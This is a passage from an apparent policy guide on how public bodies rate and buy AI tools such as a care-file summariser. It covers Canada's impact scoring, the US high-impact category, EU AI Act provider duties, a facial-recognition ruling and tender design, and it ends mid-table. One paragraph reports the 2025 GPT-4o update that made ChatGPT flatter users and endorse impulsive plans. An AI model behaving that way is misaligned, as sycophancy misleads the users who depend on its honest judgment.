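Canadian federal departments must rate any automated system that makes or supports an administrative decision, such as granting a benefit. They use the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a page dated May 2026, departments complete the assessment when design begins and again before launch, then publish the final result. The questionnaire has an open licence, so a council in any country can use it, although the result would have no legal force there.

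Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system stays in scope even if a person makes the final decision. The guide expressly includes systems that summarise client information for officers who determine eligibility. The European Commission's draft might exempt the same system if the officer also reads the source documents.

The answers about risk add up to a raw score *R* of at most 169 points, and the answers about safeguards to a mitigation score *M* of at most 77:

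- If *M* is below 80% of 77, the final score is *R*.
- If *M* is 80% of 77 or more, the final score is 0.85 × *R*.

The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels applies. Officials set the points for each question by judging how significant it was compared with the others, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean a 60% chance of harm.

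Higher levels bring stricter requirements. Those in the table come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, except the number of experts, which comes from the Government of Canada's newer *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

| Level | Score | Expert reviewers | Who may decide | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
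| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system alone | No special approval |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one | The system alone | No special approval |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one | A person | The department's most senior official |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

From Level II, the department must also tell people about the system and explain any decision that denies them a benefit. From Level III, staff must take training courses and the department must have a plan for outages. A council could copy most of this, with its chief executive approving Level III uses and its elected members approving Level IV uses.

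The expert reviewers begin by checking the department's answers and confirming the level. If they find discrepancies, they pause the review until the department has dealt with them. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for a review. It also warns against departments reviewing each other's systems, which is relevant if two neighbouring councils offer to check each other's ratings.

### The American "high-impact" category

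The US scheme sorts AI uses into two classes and doesn't use points. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which tells federal agencies how to manage their use of AI. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. That includes decisions about access to important government services. Human oversight doesn't by itself take a use out of the category.

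The memorandum lists uses that are presumed to be high-impact, but an agency can rebut the presumption in writing. An agency must test a high-impact system before using it, write an impact assessment and monitor the results. It must also train the staff who use the system, provide human oversight, let affected people appeal and take account of feedback from users and the public. The agency's chief AI officer can waive individual practices. Agencies had a year to put the practices in place and were then supposed to stop using systems that didn't comply.

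Under this test, the summariser is high-impact when a social worker sets someone's hours from the page alone. If she reads the page to prepare for a visit and later reads the file, the page is hardly a principal basis for her decision. The American test therefore depends on almost the same fact as the European filter, and an official who wants to avoid the extra work can argue that a summary is only one input among several.

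Canada rules out that argument by including the summary from the start, but officials filling in its questionnaire still have many smaller chances to choose a convenient answer. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI, notes that impact assessments work only as well as the institution's incentives and its way of carrying out the assessments allow. A council that has already announced savings from the summariser has a strong incentive to find that the risk is moderate.

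### Scoring the summariser

A Canadian assessment illustrates how the points work. Public Services and Procurement Canada, which runs the federal payroll, rated an assistant that summarises old pay disputes and advises staff on how to resolve them. The department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, completed with an older version of the questionnaire, gave the project three points for intense public scrutiny, three for vulnerable clients and four for making assessments that require judgment. It added one point for "little to no impact" on people's rights and two for "moderate impact" on their health and well-being. The deduction for safeguards reduced the raw score of 54 to 46, which put the project at Level II.

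The next table gives illustrative scores for the council's summariser in two uses. The maximums are Canada's current ones, and the scores assume that impact answers still earn one to four points.

| Area | Maximum | Preparing a visit | Setting hours from the page alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 10 | 10 |
| System | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Impact | 52 | 17 | 35 |
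| Data | 55 | 33 | 33 |
| Total | 169 | 81 (48%, Level II) | 99 (59%, Level III) |

Everything except impact adds up to 64 points in both columns, or 38% of the maximum. A tool that sends sensitive files to another company's foundation model would therefore reach Level II before the council considered how a mistake could affect people. The columns differ in their answers about effects on people, because a mistake is easier to correct during a visit than after care has been cut.

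The deduction for safeguards can undo this distinction. If the council earns 61 of the 77 mitigation points, its score for setting hours stays at 99 and the use is Level III. At 62 points it qualifies for the deduction, and its score falls to 84, just under 50%. The use then drops to Level II, where the Canadian rules no longer require a person to make the final decision. Publishing one more document might earn the missing point. Good safeguards deserve some credit, but many of the questions concern records and procedures, and an audit trail doesn't correct a summary that omits a fall. At the design stage, the department also answers many of them based on what it plans to do. The council should therefore rate its use on the raw score.

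A provider that withholds information can also lower the score. Under the Canadian instructions, departments should choose the lowest-scoring answer if they don't know the right one. Suppose 16 of the 99 points depend on facts about the model that the summariser's provider won't reveal. Without those points, the score is 83, or 49%, and the use again falls to Level II. The council can avoid this by scoring the use twice, once with the lowest answer to every unknown and once with the highest. If the two scores give different levels, it should use the higher level until the provider answers.

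The questionnaire also leaves out the most useful result of a local test, the overall rate of serious errors. The questions in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) cover whether a department tests for bias, compares groups and monitors performance, but none covers that rate. A system that is wrong in 10% of cases can therefore score the same as one wrong in 0.1%. The council needs to make meeting the pass mark in its own test a separate condition, which a low questionnaire score can't override.

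### When a full review pays

The council can't examine every product this thoroughly. Suppose a full review, with legal classification, evidence from the provider and a local test, costs €20,000. A high-risk product that nobody reviews causes €250,000 of expected harm, and a review prevents 60% of it. If *p* is the chance that the low-risk label is wrong, the review pays when:

*p* × 0.6 × €250,000 > €20,000, so *p* > 13%

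If about 21% of low-risk labels are wrong, as in the earlier illustrative market, the review prevents €31,500 of expected harm and is worth its cost.

The council can also run a quick check, which is cheaper than a full review. Staff compare the brochure with the list in Annex III, send the provider a few questions and try the product on 30 cases. Suppose this check costs €2,000 and prevents 20% of the harm. The table shows the expected benefit of each option minus its cost.

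| Chance that the label is wrong | Quick check | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | €2,000 | −€8,000 |
| 15% | €5,500 | €2,500 |
| 21% | €8,500 | €11,500 |

Above 13%, the full review is better than doing nothing, but it is better than the quick check only above 18%. In practice, the council would often start with the quick check and go on to the full review if it found something worrying, such as a brochure that contradicts the instructions.

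The result depends heavily on the size of the harm. If a wrong label on the study assistant would cause €30,000 of harm at one school, a full review could prevent at most €18,000 of it and would never be worth its €20,000 cost. If ten schools shared one review, each would pay €2,000, and the threshold would fall to about 11%.

A review also prevents harm only if the organisation can still act on it. If the council has already signed a five-year contract and dismissed the staff who used to read the files, the true figure may be close to zero rather than the 60% in the formula. The label on the hospital's product may be legally correct, so the hospital should enter the chance that its doctors use the product in a riskier way than the label suggests.

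### Harms that money does not capture

A figure like €250,000 is most misleading when it covers only what the council would pay. A resident who loses overnight care and moves into a residential home may never claim compensation, and the move might save the council money. The estimate has to include what the resident loses, and some of those losses can't sensibly be given a price. A file that wrongly describes someone as aggressive may humiliate them even if it never affects their care. A tool that describes women's needs less directly than men's treats women unfairly even if each woman loses only half an hour of help a week.

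The Canadian questionnaire directly covers dignity, autonomy and rights, how long the effects last, and whether anyone can reverse them. However, it adds up points, so many small concerns can outweigh a grave one. On the scale in the payroll assessment, changing the effect on health from "little" to "very high" would add three points out of 169, less than 2%. A tool that could contribute to someone's death might still be rated moderate if it used little personal data.

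The council should therefore have some rules that don't depend on a total. It could require a full review whenever an error could cause serious injury, lead to someone losing their home or separate a family. This rule could apply to almost any product, because people can imagine how even a newsletter tool could lead to serious injury by printing the wrong date for a flu clinic. Limiting the rule to harm that could follow from a single uncorrected error would exclude most of these cases.

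Residents may also worry about things that officials haven't considered. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), produced with the GovAI Coalition, guides government staff in consulting the people a system is most likely to affect before adopting it. One purpose is to uncover false assumptions in the system's design. The council might assume that residents mainly want faster reviews, but learn from a few families that they would rather wait two weeks than have a stranger decide from one page. It could ask these families to read a summary of a fictional file and mark what they would want a social worker to know.

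### Accepting, restricting, safeguarding or refusing

The council can accept the provider's label when the planned use matches the intended purpose, the product has passed at least a quick test, and somebody would notice and correct most mistakes before they did harm. The school can accept it for pupils who revise with the study assistant, because teachers see the pupils' work every week. Accepting the label still means making a member of staff responsible for the product and setting a date to review it.

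Restricting the use makes sense when only some functions are safe enough. The school could keep the practice questions and the list of topics that pupils got wrong, but hide the predicted grades, since a year group of 60 pupils is too small to show that the predictions are reliable. The hospital could use the drafted notes and ask the provider to disable the text box.

Veterans Affairs Canada restricts how staff use a product much like the council's. Its Claim Summary Tool condenses medical and service records for staff who decide on disability benefits, and the department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) describes summaries that link to the original documents. If the summary supports a favourable decision, staff can approve the application without reading every document. If it doesn't, they must read the whole file before deciding. The department reports that it successfully tested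 the tool by comparing decisions made with and without it, but its public explanation gives no error rate. The department tells veterans in their decision letter if staff used the tool, and veterans can request a copy of the summary.

This rule adds checking where an omission would hurt the applicant. The council could adopt it by requiring staff to read the full file whenever the page points towards fewer hours. If the council does 2,000 reviews a year, a full file takes two hours to read, and 15% of the pages point to a cut, staff would spend 600 hours a year reading those files, compared with 4,000 hours for all of them.

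The rule works less well for home care than for a yes-or-no benefit. A person who keeps eight hours of care may need twelve, but because no cut is proposed, nobody has to open the file. The council could read a random 5% of the remaining files to see how often this happens, which would take another 170 hours. It should also enforce the rule in its software, for example by blocking any reduction in the case system until the social worker has opened the file. A written policy alone would probably fail on the busy days when people rely on the page.

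If the council wants staff to set hours from the page alone, it should apply high-risk safeguards even if the provider's legal label is correct. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) recommends that human oversight be proportionate to the risk, with more formal, robust and fail-safe processes where the risk is high. For the council, "fail-safe" could mean that a person's existing hours continue if the tool breaks down or nobody is available to check its output. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a British report on automated decisions written with the law firm Shoosmiths, says human review must be timely, meaningful and competent, and more than a token gesture, so the council would need to give social workers more than four minutes per case.

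The council could also show residents the page before the decision so that they can correct it, and record which version of the tool produced the page. It would repeat the test with planted errors every few months. If these safeguards take up most of the staff time that the summariser saves, the restricted use is the better choice.

Refusing the product is appropriate when it fails its test for every use the council cares about, when an error could do irreversible harm and the provider won't allow a test, or when a restriction can't be enforced. The hospital, for example, should choose another tool if the text box names likely diseases, the provider can't disable it, and doctors keep using it despite instructions not to.

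Whatever the deployer decides, it should record the approved uses, the evidence, the product version, the date and the name of the person who made the decision. That person should not be the manager whose budget depends on savings from the product.

### The cost of rating too high

A council can also be too cautious. If it fully reviewed 100 products that each had an 8% chance of being wrongly labelled, it would spend €2 million to prevent €1.2 million of harm. Reviewers would also have less time for the few products that needed a full review, and staff who had filled in the same long form for a spelling checker and a care summariser might stop taking it seriously.

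Staff may also respond to a refusal by using a worse tool. A social worker who has to read a ten-year case file in one morning can paste it into a free chatbot on her own phone. The council then has no control over the settings, no record of the output and no agreement about what happens to the data.

Some invented figures show when a refusal backfires. Suppose serious mistakes affect 3 of every 1,000 care reviews if staff use no AI, 4 if they use the approved summariser and 8 if they use an unapproved chatbot. If the council refuses the summariser and staff use a chatbot in a share *s* of reviews, the number of serious mistakes per 1,000 is:

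3 + 5*s*

This exceeds 4 once *s* is above 20%. Refusing the tool would then cause more harm than approving it, even though the approved tool is slightly worse than no AI at all.

A provider can abuse this argument, because a salesperson can always claim that staff will otherwise use a chatbot. The claim supports buying the summariser only if it is clearly safer than the chatbot and staff would switch. The council can compare their safety by running both on the same invented files. Before deciding, it can also survey staff anonymously about whether they would switch, and promise not to punish anyone for an honest answer.

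Restricting a product instead of refusing it often keeps staff from looking for another tool. Social workers who are allowed to use the summariser to prepare visits have much less reason to look elsewhere, and the council can see what they do with it. A council that does refuse a product should offer other help with the underlying problem, such as a good search function for old case notes.

### What reopens a rating

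A rating applies to one version of a product and one use. Canadian departments must update their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. Under the Canadian guide on scope, significant changes include better analytical capabilities, a new group of clients, and use for a related or different service. Departments don't need a new assessment for security patches, routine maintenance, a move to another host, or retraining that doesn't significantly affect how the system works.

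Deployers will find the exception for retraining hard to apply, because they can't tell whether the effect is significant until they have tested the new version. The table shows how the council could respond to different events.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The provider replaces the underlying model | Repeat the local test before relying on the new version |
| The provider switches on a new feature or agent function | Turn it off until the council has classified and tested it |
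| Staff start using the product for another decision | Classify that use and score it separately |
| An error reaches a decision about a resident | Pause similar uses and find out why the check failed |
| The error rate rises in monthly samples | Retest and restrict the use in the meantime |
| None of these within a year | Confirm that the recorded uses and version are still right |

A model update can change a product's behaviour in ways its makers don't expect. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter its users noticeably more, endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company explained that its standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert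 testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured flattery.

If the same thing happened to the model behind the study assistant, the assistant might still solve every equation correctly while telling pupils that their wrong methods were clever. A test that only checked its solutions would miss the change. The school should keep a set of wrong answers from invented pupils and check that the assistant still corrects them. Providers can often build on a dated version of a model, which delays such changes until the developer retires that version. The school should ask whether its provider does this.

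When the model changes, the council should run the old and new versions on the same files. Suppose ten files produce a serious omission only with the new version and one only with the old. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about 1% of the time, so the council would have good reason to return to the old version if the provider still offers it. The council can run this test only if it learns of the update in time, which is one reason to require notice of updates in the contract. As a backup, it could run 20 fixed files every week and look for sudden changes in the length, style or number of missing facts.

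New functions can change the rating more than a new model does. If the provider adds an agent that drafts the decision letter and changes the care plan, a tool that used to inform a decision now helps to carry it out. The council's approval should list the permitted functions, so that any added later are forbidden until someone reviews them. New uses by staff are harder to notice because the software doesn't change. Veterans Affairs Canada expects that it may extend its tool to other disability benefits, which the Canadian guide would count as use for a related service. In a council, the extension might begin with one team using the summariser for child-protection files, so managers should ask about new uses at regular team meetings.

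A single serious error doesn't prove that the rating was wrong. If 2% of summaries contain a serious omission, a council that produces 2,000 summaries a year should expect about 40. But if nobody catches one before a decision is made, the human check has also failed, and the council needs to know whether the social worker missed the omission or never opened the file. If she never opened it, the same failure has probably happened in other cases.

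To detect a gradual rise in errors, the council could check 50 random summaries against the full files each month. If 2% of all summaries had a serious omission, the check would find one in an average month and four or more in only about 2% of months. The council could therefore retest whenever it finds at least four, which would mean a false alarm roughly once every five years. If the rate rose to 8%, the check would reach that threshold within one month 57% of the time and within two months 82%. Staff would produce about 330 summaries in those two months, around 27 of them with a serious omission, so the council should recheck any cuts it made in that period.

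## Legal consequences of disagreeing with the provider

An organisation doesn't change its legal role by applying stricter internal standards to an AI product. A council is still the deployer even if it requires social workers to read the full file, writes "high-risk" on an internal form or runs tests that no law requires.

The council's records can later be evidence that it changed the product's purpose, which can make the council the provider. A note that staff set care hours from the page although the provider forbids it is evidence of this, while a note that the tool is "high-risk under our policy" only shows caution. Softer wording wouldn't help, because the change of purpose comes from how staff use the tool.

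### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, which the European Commission has republished with the July 2026 amendments, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
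- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't classified as high-risk, and the system becomes high-risk as a result.

The lawyer Wesley Horion told Out-Law, Pinsent Masons' news service, that a provider's classification can affect others further along the supply chain, including those who take over the provider's responsibilities by modifying or rebranding a product. A council that puts its own logo on a summariser wrongly labelled low-risk could therefore become the provider of a high-risk system without knowing it.

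An organisation can change an AI system's purpose without modifying the model. In one of Schnurr's cases, a company builds a recruiting tool that sends CVs to a general AI system and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider because it has given the system a recruitment purpose.

The legal position is less clear when staff gradually start using a product in a high-risk way without anyone deciding that they should. Schnurr wants official guidance on this, and the European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Until they appear, a manager who learns that social workers set hours from the page alone should either stop the practice or get legal advice. If managers know about the practice and let it continue, it looks much more like a decision by the council.

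A council that became the provider would take on the duties in Article 16 and related articles. It would have to:

- manage the system's risks throughout its life and meet requirements for data quality, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- make sure the system keeps logs and that people can oversee it
- write technical documentation and instructions, and keep the documentation for ten years
- run a quality management system
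- assess the system's conformity, sign an EU declaration, add the CE mark and register the system
- monitor the system in use, correct faults and report serious incidents.

The council could carry out the conformity assessment for the summariser itself, but it would struggle to document a model that another company trained. The earlier estimate of €216,000 to €319,000 for the first year was for a company assessing its own product, and a council would start with less knowledge. It would usually do better to restrict how it uses the summariser, or to ask the provider to extend the intended purpose and carry out the assessment.

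Breaking these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower figure is the limit for small and medium-sized companies and, since July 2026, for slightly larger ones. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies.

### What the original provider has to hand over

When a deployer becomes the provider, the original provider loses that role for the system but has to help the new provider. The 2024 Act described this help only in general terms. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, specifies that it includes, where relevant, technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. An original provider that refuses now risks a fine, although it can still protect its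 trade secrets.

The original provider doesn't have to do any of this if it "clearly specified" that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. But under the Commission's draft guidelines, a disclaimer in the terms of use doesn't keep a product out of the high-risk class if the provider's marketing promotes the use that the disclaimer forbids. The table applies both rules to a council that sets hours from a summary alone, assuming that this is a high-risk use.

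| The provider's materials | Who is the provider for this use | Does the original provider have to help? |
|---|---|---|
| All of them clearly exclude decisions about hours | The council | No |
| The terms exclude such decisions, but the brochure promotes them | The original provider | It has the full duties itself |
| They describe only visit preparation and don't mention decisions | The council | Yes |
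| They present a general assistant and exclude nothing | The original provider | It has the full duties itself |

The two rules are compatible, but together they limit the duty to help mainly to specialised products whose providers never thought to rule out the high-risk use. A provider can avoid the duty by consistently excluding that use in all its documents, and its lawyers will probably advise it to. This is fair to a provider that gave an honest warning, but it would leave the council with all the duties and no right to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

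The outcome in the second row is also less certain than it looks. The Commission's draft isn't binding, and a court might decide that a plain sentence in the terms was clear enough despite the brochure. The council would then be the provider, without any help. So the council shouldn't start a use that the terms forbid just because the brochure shows it.

Schnurr asked in June 2026 where such an exclusion has to appear and whether the provider must also block the use technically. The final law specifies neither. He also noted that Article 25 requires companies that supply parts of a high-risk system to agree in writing what help they will give. This rule, he pointed out, has no matching exception. A council that had become the provider could try to rely on this rule, but nobody knows yet whether that would work.

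The exception is also badly drafted. Read literally, it cancels the whole paragraph, including the sentence that ends the original provider's role, so the council and the company might both count as providers. Lawmakers probably meant to remove only the duty to help, since the rest of the exception mentions only that duty.

### When the high-risk rules start

The 2026 amendment postponed Article 25, along with other rules. The date Article 25 takes effect depends on the kind of system and when the system first reached the market.

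| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III system, first marketed on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| AI in a regulated product, first marketed on or after 2 August 2028 | From the start |
| Older system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
| Any other older system | Only if its design changes significantly |

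According to the amending law's preamble, the date the first unit went on the market counts for every later unit of the same type and model. If the summariser's provider lawfully sold its first copy in November 2027, it could sell unchanged copies to other councils without meeting the high-risk requirements until August 2030. A private school using an older, unchanged study assistant might never benefit from those requirements. The Commission's May 2026 draft still gives the outdated cut-off of 2 August 2026 for older systems.

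Products built on foundation models rarely go that long without changing. It is uncertain whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change of design. Schnurr raises the same question about the Act's related concept of a "substantial modification" and thinks the answer depends partly on what the provider planned for in its first conformity assessment, but the summariser never had such an assessment.

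Unfinished technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The European Parliament reports that the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out in October 2026 and that the rest were still in development.

### What binds deployers before then

Some of the AI Act already applies. Since February 2025, deployers have had to address their staff's AI literacy, whatever the product's risk class. The 2026 amendment softened this duty, so deployers must take measures to support AI literacy but don't have to guarantee any particular level. Teaching social workers how AI summaries omit information would be a sensible measure.

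Data protection law is more demanding. Under Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data must assess the impact beforehand if the processing is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. The Regulation lists large-scale use of health data as an example, so the council almost certainly needs an assessment for the summariser. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. If a high risk remains, the council must consult the data protection authority before processing starts. The provider's "not high-risk" label concerns a different law and doesn't remove any of these duties.

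The GDPR also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A pupil could make a similar argument about a predicted grade that teachers follow without looking at anything else.

Negligence law varies by country, but courts generally ask whether an organisation took reasonable care and whether its failure caused the harm. If a hospital knowingly lets doctors use the text box for diagnosis, a label that covers only documentation would be a weak defence. English courts are more reluctant to award damages against councils over welfare decisions, so a resident who loses care would more often ask a court to review the decision.

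Not testing a product carries legal risk, because a court can find that a careful organisation would have run the test. An English case about equality law shows how badly a public body can fare if it never checked. Some managers may still think it safer not to test because a bad result on file could help a claimant, and it certainly would if the council ignored it.

### Bridges v South Wales Police

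From 2017, South Wales Police tried out live facial recognition in public places. Cameras scanned the faces of passers-by, and NEC software compared them with a watchlist. If the software found a match, an officer looked at both pictures before anyone approached the person. The system deleted the facial data of people who didn't match almost immediately.

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, was near the cameras while shopping in December 2017 and again at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. He sued the police with support from the campaign group Liberty. The High Court dismissed his claim in 2019, but the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds in August 2020.

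The judges found that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference with Bridges' privacy lacked a sufficient legal basis. They also found the data protection assessment deficient because it wrongly assumed that the cameras did not infringe his right to privacy. They rejected his argument that using the cameras was disproportionate, and another about a separate data protection document.

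For buyers of AI products, the most important ground was the public sector equality duty. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires British public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The police had considered whether they might discriminate directly, but not whether the software might make more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities.

A police witness gave figures for 290 alerts:

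| Person flagged | Alerts | False matches | Share that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 84 | 82% |

The witness explained that many of the false matches for women came from two women on the watchlist whose faces resembled many others. The court wasn't reassured by the police's figures, because the system had deleted the data of everyone it hadn't flagged, so nobody knew how many women, or people of each ethnic group, had passed the cameras.

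A witness from NEC said the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnic groups, but the company kept the details confidential, which the judges thought was commercially understandable. The police couldn't delegate their duty, however, and they had never checked for bias or had someone independent do so. Having an officer check each match didn't satisfy the duty either, because people also make mistakes and the duty concerns what a public body considers before and while it uses a system.

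The court ruled that the police broke the law by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, though it didn't find that the software was biased. A British council that accepts "we have tested for bias, but the results are confidential" from its summariser's provider would be in much the same position. It could do better by running Rickman's gender-swap test on its own case notes.

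The police eventually got test results in 2023, when the National Physical Laboratory, a British public research institute, reported on NEC's software for two police forces. The laboratory found no significant differences in false matches between ethnic groups at the stricter alert settings, but more false matches for Black people at looser ones. The police could not have learned which setting to use from a supplier's general statement about bias.

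The judgment binds lower courts in England and Wales but not courts in the EU, and the equality duty covers only public bodies and others carrying out public functions. The judges also stressed that facial recognition was new and controversial, so a court might expect less checking of a tool that summarises notes, though it would probably still expect some.

### When a fundamental rights assessment is due

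Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act also requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they deploy most Annex III high-risk systems. The assessment covers how and how often the organisation will use the system, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and how people can complain.

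Under the original Act (European Union, 2024), the duty to carry out an assessment applies to the first use. In similar cases, a deployer can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. The deployer must update the assessment when something relevant changes and send the results to the market surveillance authority. Since the 2026 amendment, it can reuse or refer to relevant parts of its data protection assessment.

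The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act, has drafted a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment with input from the EU's fundamental rights agency. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the duty to carry out the assessment starts on 2 December 2027 and that deployers will have to use the final template. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until 15 January 2027.

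The council's duty to do an assessment under Article 27 depends on whether the system is high-risk in law, not on the council's internal rating or the provider's label. If the summariser's provider has wrongly used the filter, the system is high-risk and the council must do an assessment once the rules apply to it. A council that seriously doubts the provider's label should therefore do one, especially as much of the work will already be in its data protection assessment. Article 27 doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are regulated products, so the hospital wouldn't need an assessment for its note-taking tool if the tool is high-risk only as a medical device.

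### Reporting a suspected misclassification

Anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. The council should first put its reasons to the provider in writing, because the provider may correct the brochure or explain something the council has missed.

If that fails, the council can set out its case under the headings that national authorities must use when they ask the AI Office to step in: the company's name, the facts, the provisions it may have broken, the reasons for suspicion and any harm. For the summariser, the council would attach dated copies of the brochure and instructions, the database entry, its table of uses and its test results. Before sending these, it should examine its own use critically, because the authority may conclude that the council changed the summariser's purpose.

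Under Article 80, an authority that examines a provider's use of the filter can set a deadline for the provider to correct the classification and make the system comply with the Act. If the provider doesn't act in time, the authority can restrict the product or take it off the market. Schnurr observes that this procedure relies heavily on the provider's written assessment. Article 80 covers only systems that a provider exempted with the filter. The study assistant's provider says its product was never on the list, so a complaint about it would have to rely on the authority's general powers.

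A complaint in 2026 will probably achieve little, because Article 6 doesn't apply yet and an authority can't enforce duties that haven't started. Providers of older products sold to public authorities may have until 2030 to comply. A complaint also doesn't suspend the product, so the council still has to protect its residents.

Some complaints belong with the AI Office. Since the 2026 amendment, it alone supervises providers that build a system on their own foundation model or one from the same corporate group, with exceptions including AI in regulated products. If the council's social workers used ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI. A national authority would supervise the summariser's provider if it uses an unrelated company's model, and the provider of the hospital's tool if the tool is a medical device. The council would answer to its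 national authority whichever body supervises the provider.

If a complaint reaches the wrong place, the national authority can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the AI Office has four months to say whether it will act. The AI Office can inspect company premises, make a company's promises binding and impose fines. It must also publish these decisions with the companies' names, so other buyers will be able to check them.

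The AI Office's power to fine expires five years after an infringement ends. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that under draft rules six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Restarting the period would help with harm that takes years to notice, such as a pupil's wrong placement.

Equality bodies can also ask the market surveillance authority for documents they need for their work, and the authority must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. An equality body could therefore see an assessment that the provider refused to show the council. It could ask for the council's records too.

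### The case for a single European classification

The AI Act is meant to create one set of rules for the whole EU market, and the European Commission says its draft guidelines aim to help apply them uniformly. A provider could reasonably object that local ratings undermine this. Suppose 300 councils each send the summariser's provider their own questions, and each set takes 20 hours to answer. That is 6,000 hours, more than a year's work for three full-time employees. A large company can handle this more easily than a start-up, so local reclassification may leave councils with fewer products to choose from. Two residents with the same needs could also get different protection because they live in different council areas.

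Inconsistent ratings are a real drawback, but most of these ratings don't change a product's legal class, and councils that use a product for different decisions have good reason to rate it differently. Providers' self-assessments aren't very uniform either. Two companies can sell nearly identical summarisers, and one may call its product exempt while the other calls it high-risk. A well-founded complaint can make the law's application more uniform, because the authority's decision applies to every copy of the product in the EU.

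The objection is stronger for Article 25. If the threshold were as low as Schnurr fears, one general assistant could have hundreds of legal providers, most of them unable to carry out a provider's duties. A sensible threshold would apply only if the organisation had adopted the new purpose, for example by building it into a procedure or knowingly letting it continue. Data protection and equality law would still cover occasional misuse.

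National rules could also conflict with the Act. According to its preamble, member states may not restrict the marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act allows it. A single school that declines to use predicted grades is only deciding how to teach. If an education ministry banned every school from using products that the Act treats as not high-risk, a provider would have a much stronger argument that the state had restricted the market.

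## Tenders, contracts and joint buying

The AI Act gives a council few rights to see how a provider classified or tested its product, but the council can require this evidence as a condition of purchase. Companies accept such conditions most readily while they are competing for the contract, so the council should put its questions, tests and required promises into the tender.

### From market questions to the pilot

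EU procurement law lets public buyers talk to companies before a tender, as long as none of them gains an unfair advantage. The council can ask several providers of summarisers which sensitive uses they exclude, whether they would accept a test on the council's own files and how far ahead they learn of a model change. Their answers help the council set realistic demands. If every provider hears of changes only 30 days ahead, demanding six months' notice may leave the council with no bids.

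The specification should describe the decision that staff will make with the product. If it says only "a summariser for adult social care", each provider can assume a use that fits its low-risk label. If it states that social workers will read the summary before setting someone's hours of care, a provider has to support that use, object to it or decline to bid. Buyers can also easily remove risky functions through the specification. The school can require a dashboard that works with the predicted grades hidden, and the hospital can require a text box that it can switch off.

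Most tenders award points for price and quality, so a low price can make up for bad test results. In an invented example, a council tests two summarisers on 200 files each. Provider A's product makes 12 severe errors and provider B's makes two.

| Criterion | Maximum | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 50 | 50 | 28 |
| Local test | 30 | 5 | 27 |
| Service | 20 | 15 | 13 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 68 |

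Provider A wins with a product that fails in 6% of cases. A pass mark of at most two severe errors would have excluded it before the council counted points. The council has to announce the pass mark in the tender documents and can't change it after seeing the results. It also shouldn't give extra points for tiny differences, since two equally good products can easily make one and three errors in 200 cases.

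Testing every bid takes a lot of staff time, so the council could test only the two or three leading ones. Or it could sign a contract that begins with a paid two-month pilot and continues only if the product passes. In both cases the tender has to describe the test.

### How bargaining power falls after signature

Suppose the provider expects a €60,000 profit from the contract and would have to spend €3,000 to give the council a test account. The cost of refusing to provide the account depends on how much the refusal raises the provider's chance of losing the contract. The percentages in the table are invented.

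| Stage | Added chance of losing the business | Expected cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the award | 20% | €12,000 |
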